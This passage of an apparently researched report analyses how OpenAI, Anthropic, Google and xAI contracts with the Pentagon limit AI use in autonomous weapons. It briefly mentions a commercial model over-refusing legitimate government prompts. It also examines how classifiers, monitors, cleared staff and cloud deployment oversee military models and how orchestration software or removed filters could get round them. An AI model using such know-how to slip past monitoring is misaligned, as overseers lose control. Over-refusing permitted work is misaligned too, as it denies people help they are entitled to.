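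Within weeks Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up contract for classified networks on these terms. OpenAI signed its own on February 27.

### OpenAI's weapons clause

When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's deal with the Pentagon, he named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of two safety principles in the agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed". The day after the announcement, OpenAI published part of the contract and three "red lines" in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). One red line rules out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract has exceptions.

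The contract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, find that these conditions set no real limit, because the military defines its own operational requirements and no established protocols for such AI exist. The claim about protocols is slightly overstated, because the directive's tests and senior review are oversight protocols for weapons and are more than ten years old, although the Pentagon writes those too.

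The published text then says that nobody will use the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but it defines none of these words. A model in role 4, which sends the fire order after an officer has approved the truck, is presumably not acting independently. In role 5, where the model fires unless an officer objects, the Pentagon could argue that the officer's power to veto means the model is not independent, while OpenAI could argue that it clearly is. The meaning of "autonomous weapons" is just as uncertain. A model that commands ordinary drones directs autonomous weapons only if the drones and the software together count as one weapon system, which the Pentagon has not confirmed.

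The restriction applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This condition matters most because the US Department of Defense does not require human control of each strike. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppose the senior officials have approved a launcher-hunting system for role 6 because they decided that the commander's morning order involves enough human judgment. When the model picks out the truck and sends a drone, no rule requires a person to control that strike, so the restriction does not apply. The contract permits the use because it is lawful. OpenAI's model would therefore have directed an autonomous weapon without breaching the clause.

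OpenAI could reply that "human control" loosely means whatever human role the directive requires, such as operators being able to switch a weapon's functions on and off. On this reading, the clause would forbid using the model in a weapon without such a switch, which the directive already forbids fielding. On either reading, the clause prohibits only what the Pentagon's own rules already prohibit. But it gives OpenAI a remedy, because the company says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

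That makes the clause more useful against drift in how units use a system than against a deliberate decision by senior officials. If a unit switches on automatic approval in a role-4 system, it removes the person the policy required, and the use arguably falls under the restriction, but the use would not fall under it if three senior officials had approved the same system for role 6. OpenAI would also have to find out that the unit had switched on automatic approval.

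The contract also forbids using the model to "assume other high-stakes decisions" that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities", meaning law, regulation and Pentagon policy. If the rules for an operation require an officer to approve each strike, the model may not give that approval in the officer's place. It may still recommend the strike. Whoever wrote the rules can also usually relax the approval requirement.

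The last sentence on weapons cites the directive of January 25, 2023, and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This suggests that the contract does not exclude AI from autonomous systems altogether, since there would then be little reason to mention it.

After criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on a firmer restriction within days. On March 2, they added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The word "intentionally" leaves some room, but the ban does not depend on whether another policy requires it. OpenAI announced no such change to the weapons clause. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's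 services under this agreement. Altman said those agencies would first need "a follow-on modification" to the contract (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

OpenAI says it is confident that nobody can use its models to power autonomous weapons under the deal. Besides relying on the contract, it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety stack (the trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring that come with a model), and has security-cleared staff working with the military. If those other safeguards work, the contract's weak clause matters less.

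### Can a contract freeze the law?

The clause depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that its models would therefore remain under the standards of February 2026 even if the Pentagon later relaxed them. When a user on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the company had intended the law at signing.

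Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording doesn't fix the rules as they stood at signing. The contract cites the directive by date, but only to describe what it requires, and does not incorporate its text. The contract also lacks a "freezing clause", which states that only the laws in force at signing will apply. Such clauses, found mainly in international investment agreements, would be pointless if "applicable law" already had that meaning.

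Howard and Versweyveld also draw on more than a century of court cases. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the railway stopped honouring them. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled against the Mottleys, holding that a contract valid when it was made could not be enforced after a later law prohibited it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing competitors, and Congress then abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld say the Court took this to include statutes passed later.

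These cases prove less than the article claims. The savings banks in *Winstar* won because the Court held the government liable for damages for breaking its promise. A contract can therefore make changing the rules expensive for the government even if it can't prevent the change. In the Mottleys' case, a new law forbade what their contract promised, whereas OpenAI has to worry about a new policy that permits more uses. Congress loses no power if the Pentagon promises to use a product for fewer things than the law allows, as customers do whenever they accept a restrictive licence.

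The Pentagon could have agreed to the limits OpenAI describes, but nothing in the published text shows that it did. The text refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. It dates the directive, but only in the sentence about testing. Even if a court decided that this sentence froze the testing rules of 2023, the Pentagon could still change the senior review and the standard of human judgment. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would count for little unless the Pentagon intended the same. Howard and Versweyveld accept that an unpublished part of the contract might contain a clause freezing the rules, though they would find it odd for OpenAI to leave out its best evidence.

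Several lawyers read the published wording as placing few real limits on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI sees no real restriction except that the Pentagon must follow the law and its own policies, and it can change those policies whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, said that everything after "all lawful use" is mostly "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

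A contract that follows the law as it changes could also become stricter. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's framework for autonomous weapons would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. If Congress enacted it, the law would require a form of human control in many more cases, and OpenAI's restriction would probably cover them unless the contract is in fact frozen.

The question began to matter in practice on June 5, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the Pentagon has since issued a looser version without publishing it, OpenAI believes the 2023 version still governs its models, while the Pentagon has good grounds to apply the new one. The two could go months without noticing that they disagree.

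### "Minimal refusal rates"

A separate dispute concerns how often OpenAI's military models may refuse requests. An amendment to the 2025 contract, labelled P00003 and included in the lawsuit documents, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a second document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003.

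The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was labelled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date.

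OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower, because it would still be true if the phrase had appeared in an earlier contract that has since been replaced. Another official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised to explain how the wrong document had got through several stages of review, but then stopped answering.

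The February 27 agreement still has the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. No final version of P00003 had been made public by early December 2026. The Pentagon very probably wanted such a model, because the document came from its own files and OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase. None of this proves that OpenAI agreed, because an official could have released the wrong file, and the February 6 signature may refer to a corrected text. The government could settle whether OpenAI agreed by releasing one page.

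It is also unclear how much the phrase would have changed. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it declined. A model that refused such requests in a headquarters would be useless even in role 3, so any military version has to refuse less. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. OpenAI says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off". Khlaaf and OpenAI could both be partly right if the model itself seldom refuses but runs behind classifiers that block certain requests.

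### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Oracle joined the same day. The networks have two levels, one for secret data and a higher one for the most highly classified material. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details, and the Pentagon did not disclose the payments or when the models would be available.

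The companies supply different things. NVIDIA is best known for chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services that can host other companies' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon wanted "diversity of supply" after learning that it was irresponsible to rely on one partner. He did not name Anthropic, the one large developer missing from the list. With several suppliers on the same networks, a company that insists on a restriction the others don't have can expect to lose the work to them.

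*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives the agreements' purpose as "lawful operational use". It does not define the phrase, quote any contract or mention restrictions on weapons. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its February terms to every AI company, but the announcement does not show whether any of the others accepted them.

Since June, developers have had another reason to avoid disputes over how their models are used. The White House memorandum that ordered the update of the directive also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as aimed at companies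 that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is less explicit. It objects to vendors that can block or materially alter a system without the government's approval, and a restriction that the Pentagon has signed does not clearly fall into that category. Still, a company negotiating a new contract may not want to risk asking for such a restriction.

### What the public wording permits, forbids and leaves open

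Only OpenAI's agreement has enough public text here to compare with the six roles. On weapons, it permits the Pentagon to use a model:

- to summarise intelligence, propose targets, rank them and match them with weapons (roles 1 to 3), as long as the use is lawful
- to send a strike order after a person has approved the target (role 4), if the system has passed the required tests

It forbids the Pentagon:

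- to let a model independently direct an autonomous weapon where a law, regulation or policy requires human control
- to let a model take over any other high-stakes decision for which those rules require a person's approval
- to put AI into an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon without rigorous testing

It leaves open:

- whether a model acts "independently" when a person can veto its strikes (role 5)
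- whether a model may choose and strike targets in a weapon that senior officials have approved (role 6), which OpenAI denies but the wording appears to allow
- whether a model that commands ordinary drones is directing "autonomous weapons"
- whether the directive of 2023 or its replacement applies
- how often the military versions of the models may refuse, and what the blacked-out section on oversight requires

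## How do the limits differ from one developer to another?

Anthropic is the only large American developer known to have insisted on banning fully autonomous weapons even where the law allows them. OpenAI and Google say they oppose such weapons too, but their terms leave most of the decision to the Pentagon. xAI reportedly accepted every lawful use. The table compares the terms each company accepted for classified military work or, in Anthropic's case, refused to give up. The columns for Google and xAI are based mainly on press reports, because the government had not released their classified-network agreements to The Intercept by September 2026.

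| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden in writing** | Fully autonomous weapons; mass surveillance of Americans | Independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, worded as "should not" | No ban on weapons reported |
| **Does the ban hold where the use is lawful?** | Yes | No, on the published wording | Probably not | No ban to apply |
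| **Who interprets it?** | Disputed; Anthropic rejected wording it thought the Pentagon could set aside | Mostly the Pentagon, whose policies define it; OpenAI can terminate | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | Presumably the Pentagon |
| **Technical control** | Its own safeguards; sources disagree on how much it can see | Its own safety stack and cleared staff | Has to help adjust filters on request | Reportedly removed some restrictions |
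| **Where the model may run** | Classified networks, through Palantir | Cloud only | Classified networks, through a software interface | Classified cloud |
| **Evidence** | Company statements, some press reports | Published extract of the contract | Press reports, company statement | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |

### What Anthropic refused and what it allowed

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, a day before the talks collapsed. He ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that find and attack targets by themselves and "take humans out of the loop entirely".

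He rejected the surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, but his objection to the weapons was practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them and the guardrails they would need don't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted. The weapons ban is therefore meant to be temporary. But the statement sets no error rate or test that a better model would have to pass, so Anthropic would decide for itself when to lift the ban.

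Anthropic allowed many military uses of Claude. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the existing ones. He calls partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. This covers roles 1 to 3 and probably role 4. Role 5 is harder to place because an officer who has ninety seconds to veto a strike is still involved, so people are not "entirely" out of the loop, yet Directive 3000.09 classes such a weapon as autonomous. Anthropic's ban may therefore start later on the scale than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

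How reliable a model needs to be depends on how many decisions it makes. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quotes a person familiar with the talks who asked whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour would be too high. If a model made one decision for each of Maven's reported 5,000 targets a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce a mistake about every 200 days, and a rate of one in a hundred would produce fifty a day. Amodei's statement does not give a figure for Claude's reliability.

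Reliability also depends on the task. A model might be good enough to defend a ship against missiles, which people react to too slowly, and still confuse launchers with timber lorries. Anthropic's ban covers both uses, while the directive requires tests of each weapon. But the person who spoke to Axios also said that developers don't fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, so a model could pass its tests and still fail in the field. The ban seems a poor permanent rule but a sensible default until somebody can show good test results for a particular weapon.

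The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed as much over who would interpret the limits as over the limits themselves. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), the Pentagon's last offer included some of the language Anthropic had proposed on surveillance and autonomy. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic turned it down because the Pentagon could still have set the restrictions aside when it thought this necessary. Administration officials told Axios that the military could not be expected to argue with a company over individual uses. That is a fair objection to case-by-case vetoes, but a weaker one to a fixed ban on one kind of weapon, because both sides can read the ban in advance.

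### Anthropic's rules for everyone else

Anthropic's ordinary customers face much stricter rules than the Pentagon did. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans putting weapons on drones and developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bans tracking people or their property without their consent, and lists "battlefield management" as an example. Because the policy restricts uses rather than industries, an arms company may still use Claude for payroll. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify older rules, and they draw partly on misuse in weapons development that the company saw over the past year.

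The new version adds rules for machines that act on Claude's output without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. If the machine loses its connection to Anthropic's services, it must stop or hold a safe state. Something other than the model must enforce limits such as speed and operating area. The policy bans weapons outright, so these rules apply to machines such as survey drones, but they would also suit weapons well. A launcher-hunting drone in role 5 that followed them would hold fire if jamming cut its link, and the model could not send it outside the commander's area by misreading a map.

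The public policy lets Anthropic write different restrictions for government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so it does not settle what the Pentagon may do. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an undated page that seems older than the current policy, says the company weighs factors including the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic and how much democratic oversight it is under. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a permitted exception and keeps the ban on "the design or use of weapons". Amodei's list of military uses goes well beyond that example. Either Anthropic's contracts were looser than the page, or the company did not count planning an operation as using a weapon.

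### Google's "should not"

Google has changed its position more than any other developer. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, then a contract to analyse drone video, and the company let it expire. Its AI principles of that year ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to Data Center Dynamics. Google dropped this pledge in February 2025. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). A weapon could meet these requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should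 build AI that supports national security.

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a sentence from the contract stating that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control".

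Google's clause is better than OpenAI's in one respect. It covers a model that picks targets for twenty ordinary drones, because that is target selection even if the drones are not autonomous weapons. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the published quotations don't define "appropriate". The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which draws on reporting by The Information. If the Pentagon decided that a commander's morning order was appropriate oversight of a role-6 system, Google could disagree but apparently could not stop the Pentagon from using it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military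 AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Google says it has the same limits as its rivals. A spokesperson told Axios that the company remains committed to a "consensus" against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Google signed an agreement for classified work even though more than 580 employees had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all such work. They argued that only a refusal could guarantee that Google would not become associated with any resulting harms.

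### Three answers to one drone contest

The contracts are mostly secret, so what the companies agree to build is useful evidence of their limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon ran a $100 million prize contest for software that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google advanced in the contest but withdrew on February 11. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

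OpenAI stayed involved in a narrow role, on a team led by another company, Applied Intuition. Its models were to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. Axios reported that this role excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. But translating a command can be hard to separate from selecting a target. If a commander says "attack the trucks on the left", the model has to work out which trucks the commander means.

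xAI entered as a full competitor. It was also the developer that told the Pentagon it was fine with "all lawful use" at any level of classification, according to an unnamed source in the same Axios report. xAI did not respond to Axios' requests for comment. Its owner, Elon Musk, had long opposed developing "new tools for killing people", as Bloomberg Government notes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which signed one of the May agreements for classified networks, so two sets of terms may exist for Grok. Nothing in the press accounts mentions a limit on weapons in either.

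Google's choice shows why a limit that separates tools from weapons is weak. The company would not build software to command a drone swarm, but it supplies Gemini, a general-purpose model, on networks where the Pentagon plans strikes. If someone there connects Gemini to drone controls, the combined system could do much of what the contest's swarm software was meant to do.

### Who controls the filters?

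Trained refusals and classifiers limit a model whatever its contract permits. The Pentagon seems to have objected less to these technical limits than to contractual ones, at least with OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI wrote that the department had told the company to build the model as it liked and let it refuse what it liked, as long as OpenAI did not try to govern military operations through usage policies. *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes her view that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses.

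Google's contract requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government’s request", 9to5Google reported. That need not mean removing every filter. A consumer chatbot's ordinary filters would block much legitimate military work, and the government may only want the model to answer medical questions from a field hospital. But a developer with this duty can't count on its filters to enforce a limit that the customer disputes, and no other means of enforcement in Google's contract has been made public.

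OpenAI's contrast between its approach and that of rivals who have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" holds only for classified work. Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" before OpenAI did and had removed some restrictions in the models themselves. Most unclassified use is office work, such as making slides.

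Anthropic kept its safeguards, but two of Axios' sources disagreed about whether it had enough insight into Pentagon operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude. One doubted that it did. The other said the company had that insight and was confident that the military followed Anthropic's rules.

### Does it matter where the model runs?

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has to keep searching for targets after jamming has cut its link, but not of ordinary drones that receive commands from a model on a distant server, which is the more likely arrangement for a frontier model. Glover reports that an unnamed source made a similar point to The Verge, saying that large algorithms in the cloud already do much of the identifying, tracking and analysis that lead up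 to a strike.

The cloud restriction still has some value. Bloomberg Government points out that systems in the cloud are easier to command, control or cut off if something goes wrong. A developer that runs the servers can also update its classifiers, which it can't do for a copy inside a drone in flight. Where a model runs therefore affects how easily somebody can stop it, but not which of the six roles it can perform.

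### Hosts and open weights

Amazon and Microsoft train their own models and also host other companies'. Both signed agreements with the Pentagon in May, as did NVIDIA and Reflection. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, describes Reflection as a startup making open-source AI. The Pentagon did not say in its announcement whether any of these four contracts limits use in weapons.

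A customer who uses a model through a host may have to follow both the developer's rules and the host's. Anthropic's usage policy expressly covers people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers, so Amazon cannot waive it for them. In 2025, Amazon's general policy on responsible AI barred customers from using its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. That would explicitly forbid role 6, unless a commander's order for a whole area counts as authorisation. It is unclear whether Amazon's policy applies to the Pentagon or whether the May agreement overrides it.

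An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. The developer has no classifiers on the user's server and no account to suspend, so it relies on the licence to limit use. Meta's terms for its Llama models have long banned military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, so the terms allow some militaries to use the weights and forbid others. Many other open models come with standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that do not restrict military use. If the Pentagon gets downloadable weights from NVIDIA or Reflection, it can run them on a drone as easily as in a data centre, and only the contract or licence could prohibit this.

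### Outside the United States

France has the clearest agreement with a domestic developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, that gives all the armed services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The announcement covered access and national control of data, but not which weapons the models may direct. French control of the servers protects France against a foreign supplier changing its terms, but it also gives Mistral less power over how its models are used than OpenAI claims to have over its own.

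The Next Web contrasts the American practice of selling general models with a European one of building systems for a defined purpose, citing an AI submarine by the German defence company Helsing. A defined purpose makes a system easier to test. The contrast is not absolute, however, since Mistral, a French developer of general models, and Helsing announced a partnership in 2025 to develop AI models for defence.

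Agreements in Britain and Canada contain less about targeting. In September 2025, the British Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for secure cloud services. The contract does not show that a Gemini model has any role in strikes. Canada's August 2025 memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto developer, concerned AI in public services. Either country may have agreed to more specific military terms since.

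Israel's military reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, according to an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025. That September, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. Microsoft relied on its standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. As the cloud host, it applied its own rules to a foreign military, but over surveillance rather than weapons.

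The best evidence from China concerns DeepSeek. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models, and that procurement notices from the armed forces mentioned DeepSeek far more often than Alibaba's Qwen. A notice or a trade-fair exhibit does not prove use in the field. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and Alibaba released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, so the military did not need special terms to use those versions. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had also adapted a Llama model for intelligence work, even though Meta's licence banned military use.

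### Fifty vehicles

Suppose an officer asks a model to rank fifty vehicles for attack and send the list to the drones. What the terms permit depends on what happened before the request and what the drones do with the list. The officer may have looked at footage of all fifty vehicles and approved each one, in which case the model sets the order (role 3) and passes it on (role 4). If only twenty drones are available, that order also determines which vehicles are attacked. Alternatively, the fifty may be everything that a sensor flagged overnight, and the drones may attack whatever is on the list unless the officer objects (role 5), or without anyone checking (role 6).

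| Terms | Officer approved all fifty | Officer can only veto | Nobody checked the fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, public usage policy** | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| **Anthropic, military terms** | Probably allow | Unclear | Forbid |
| **OpenAI, published clause** | Allow if tested | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Google, reported terms** | Allow | Unclear | Unclear |
| **xAI, reported terms** | Allow if lawful | Allow if lawful | Allow if lawful |
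| **MIT or Apache 2.0 licence** | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Of these policies, only Anthropic's public one clearly forbids all three versions, because it bans targeting software of any kind. A military that wants help with targeting will not buy on those terms. Among the terms for military customers, only Anthropic's clearly forbid the version in which nobody checked the vehicles.

OpenAI's and Google's terms are unclear for different reasons. OpenAI's clause leaves open whether any law or policy requires human control of that particular strike, and whether drones that only follow a list count as autonomous weapons. Google's terms avoid the second question by naming target selection, but leave open whether the human oversight was "appropriate". In both cases the Pentagon can do much to settle the matter by approving the system under its directive before the officer makes the request.

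## Can a developer enforce its limits on a military customer?

The public evidence suggests that a developer can enforce its limits on a military customer only to a small extent. On a classified network, it may never find out that somebody has broken its rules, and if it does, it has few ways to stop them. Its strongest safeguard is to control the servers on which the model runs, as OpenAI says it does. But that control also lets a company disable a system that troops depend on, and since June 2026 it has been White House policy that no company should be able to do this.

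### What a developer can see

The best evidence on whether a developer can enforce its limits comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement, using evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. The Pentagon or a contractor runs the model, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To correct a fault or tighten a safeguard, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

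Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Only the customer's side can use them to look for breaches. The order calls Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". In February, two people familiar with the matter gave Axios conflicting accounts of how much Anthropic could see. The order supports the one who doubted that it could see enough. It also supports OpenAI's complaint that rivals relied mainly on usage policies, at least in Anthropic's case.

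When a model runs inside another firm's product, such as Palantir's, the developer is one step further away. The officer may never write to the model at all. Palantir's software can write the prompt, which might ask only whether the vehicle in a certain image is a launcher. Even a developer that could read this prompt would not know whether the answer was going into a report or to a rocket battery. (The order covers partner platforms in general and does not name Palantir, so the details there may differ.)

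A developer in this position learns how its model is used mainly by asking. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a company that supplies operational software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Michael still listed the executive's question among his reasons for calling the company a national security threat, which gives other developers a reason not to ask how their models are used.

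### Refusals, classifiers and cleared staff

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work on a classified server that the developer can't reach, and they would work on a drone with no communications link. But the model has only its prompt to go on. Even a model that refuses open requests to kill without approval can't check a statement that an officer has looked at all fifty vehicles on a list. Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A military customer will ask for the same help, often with good reason.

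Classifiers are separate programs that read prompts and answers and flag or block some of them. OpenAI says that running and updating its own classifiers lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could. A classifier might well catch an officer who tells the model to attack everything on a list without checking back. But it would struggle with orchestration software that sends the same text to OpenAI's server whether or not an officer reviews the answer. "Rank these fifty vehicles" is a role-3 request if an officer then goes through the list, but part of a role-6 system if the software forwards the list straight to the drones.

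A classifier could do better if it had evidence of the approval. The Pentagon could require officers to sign each approval digitally with their identity cards, and the classifier could block any strike order without a signature. It could also flag approvals that arrive every two seconds, since nobody examines a target that fast. These checks would catch most cases of drift from role 4 to role 5 or 6. But the Pentagon would have to build the signing step into its software and show OpenAI the approvals, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no such arrangement.

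OpenAI also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It does not claim that its staff review requests before the model answers them, and they could not do so at thousands of targets a day. A clearance also does not entitle its holder to see every operation. An engineer who discovered a breach could report it to cleared colleagues but could not lawfully publish classified details.

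Even so, cleared staff may be the most useful of these safeguards against drift. An engineer who helps a unit set up its software can see that automatic approval is switched on and ask why, whereas classifiers only process text. This works only while the unit wants the engineer there.

### Does running in the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

In principle, software on a distant server could choose targets for ordinary drones, and OpenAI's argument that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment" would then fail.

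Suppose twenty ordinary drones are searching for launchers, and each sends an image to a headquarters every few seconds. Orchestration software there passes the images to a model in a distant data centre, which labels any launcher and gives its position. The software then sends the coordinates to the nearest drone, which dives on them. As long as an officer has to approve the target before the software sends the coordinates, the system is in role 4. If somebody switches that step off, the drones, the software and the model together perform role 6, even though the model still runs in the data centre. OpenAI's claim holds only if "fully autonomous weapon" means a single machine that carries everything it needs.

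Delay limits this arrangement. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and back down, so sending an image and returning an order takes about half a second, and the model may need several seconds more to answer. In ten seconds, a truck driving at 60 km/h moves about 170 metres. A drone can compensate with a simple program that tracks the vehicle the model has picked, and it needs no tracker for a parked launcher. But a missile approaching a ship at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in the same ten seconds, so a model in the cloud would be a poor defence. Delay therefore mostly rules out the defensive uses that are easiest to justify, while attacks on ground targets remain possible.

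Jamming is the bigger obstacle, because a drone that can't send images can't use the model. But the link only has to work until the order arrives. The order can be as short as a set of coordinates, and a drone that can navigate by itself needs nothing more. Jamming that starts later prevents headquarters from calling the drone back, which makes a mistaken strike harder to stop. The coordinates could also be sent to a rocket battery well behind the front, whose link is harder to jam.

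The cloud restriction makes it harder to use OpenAI's models on drones that hunt alone in heavily jammed areas, but it does little to stop a headquarters with good communications from running a role-6 system. OpenAI depends on its classifiers, staff and contract to prevent that.

### Audits and the right to end the contract

An audit would compare the prompts, approvals and strike reports afterwards. It could reveal that a unit had approved launchers in batches of thirty, which a classifier that checks one request at a time would miss. OpenAI's published extract includes no right to audit, although the redacted section on oversight might. Some of the records an audit would need already exist, such as the risk scores in Claude Gov, but the customer holds them.

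A developer's last resort is to end the contract. To use its right to terminate, OpenAI would have to discover a breach and then show that it was one, which is hard when the clause depends on Pentagon policy. A developer whose model runs the way Claude Gov does cannot switch it off when the contract ends. If the customer kept using the model, the developer would have to go to court.

The threat to leave should work best for a company whose model the customer badly wants. Anthropic was such a company in February 2026, when Hegseth told its executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

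### The breakdown in February

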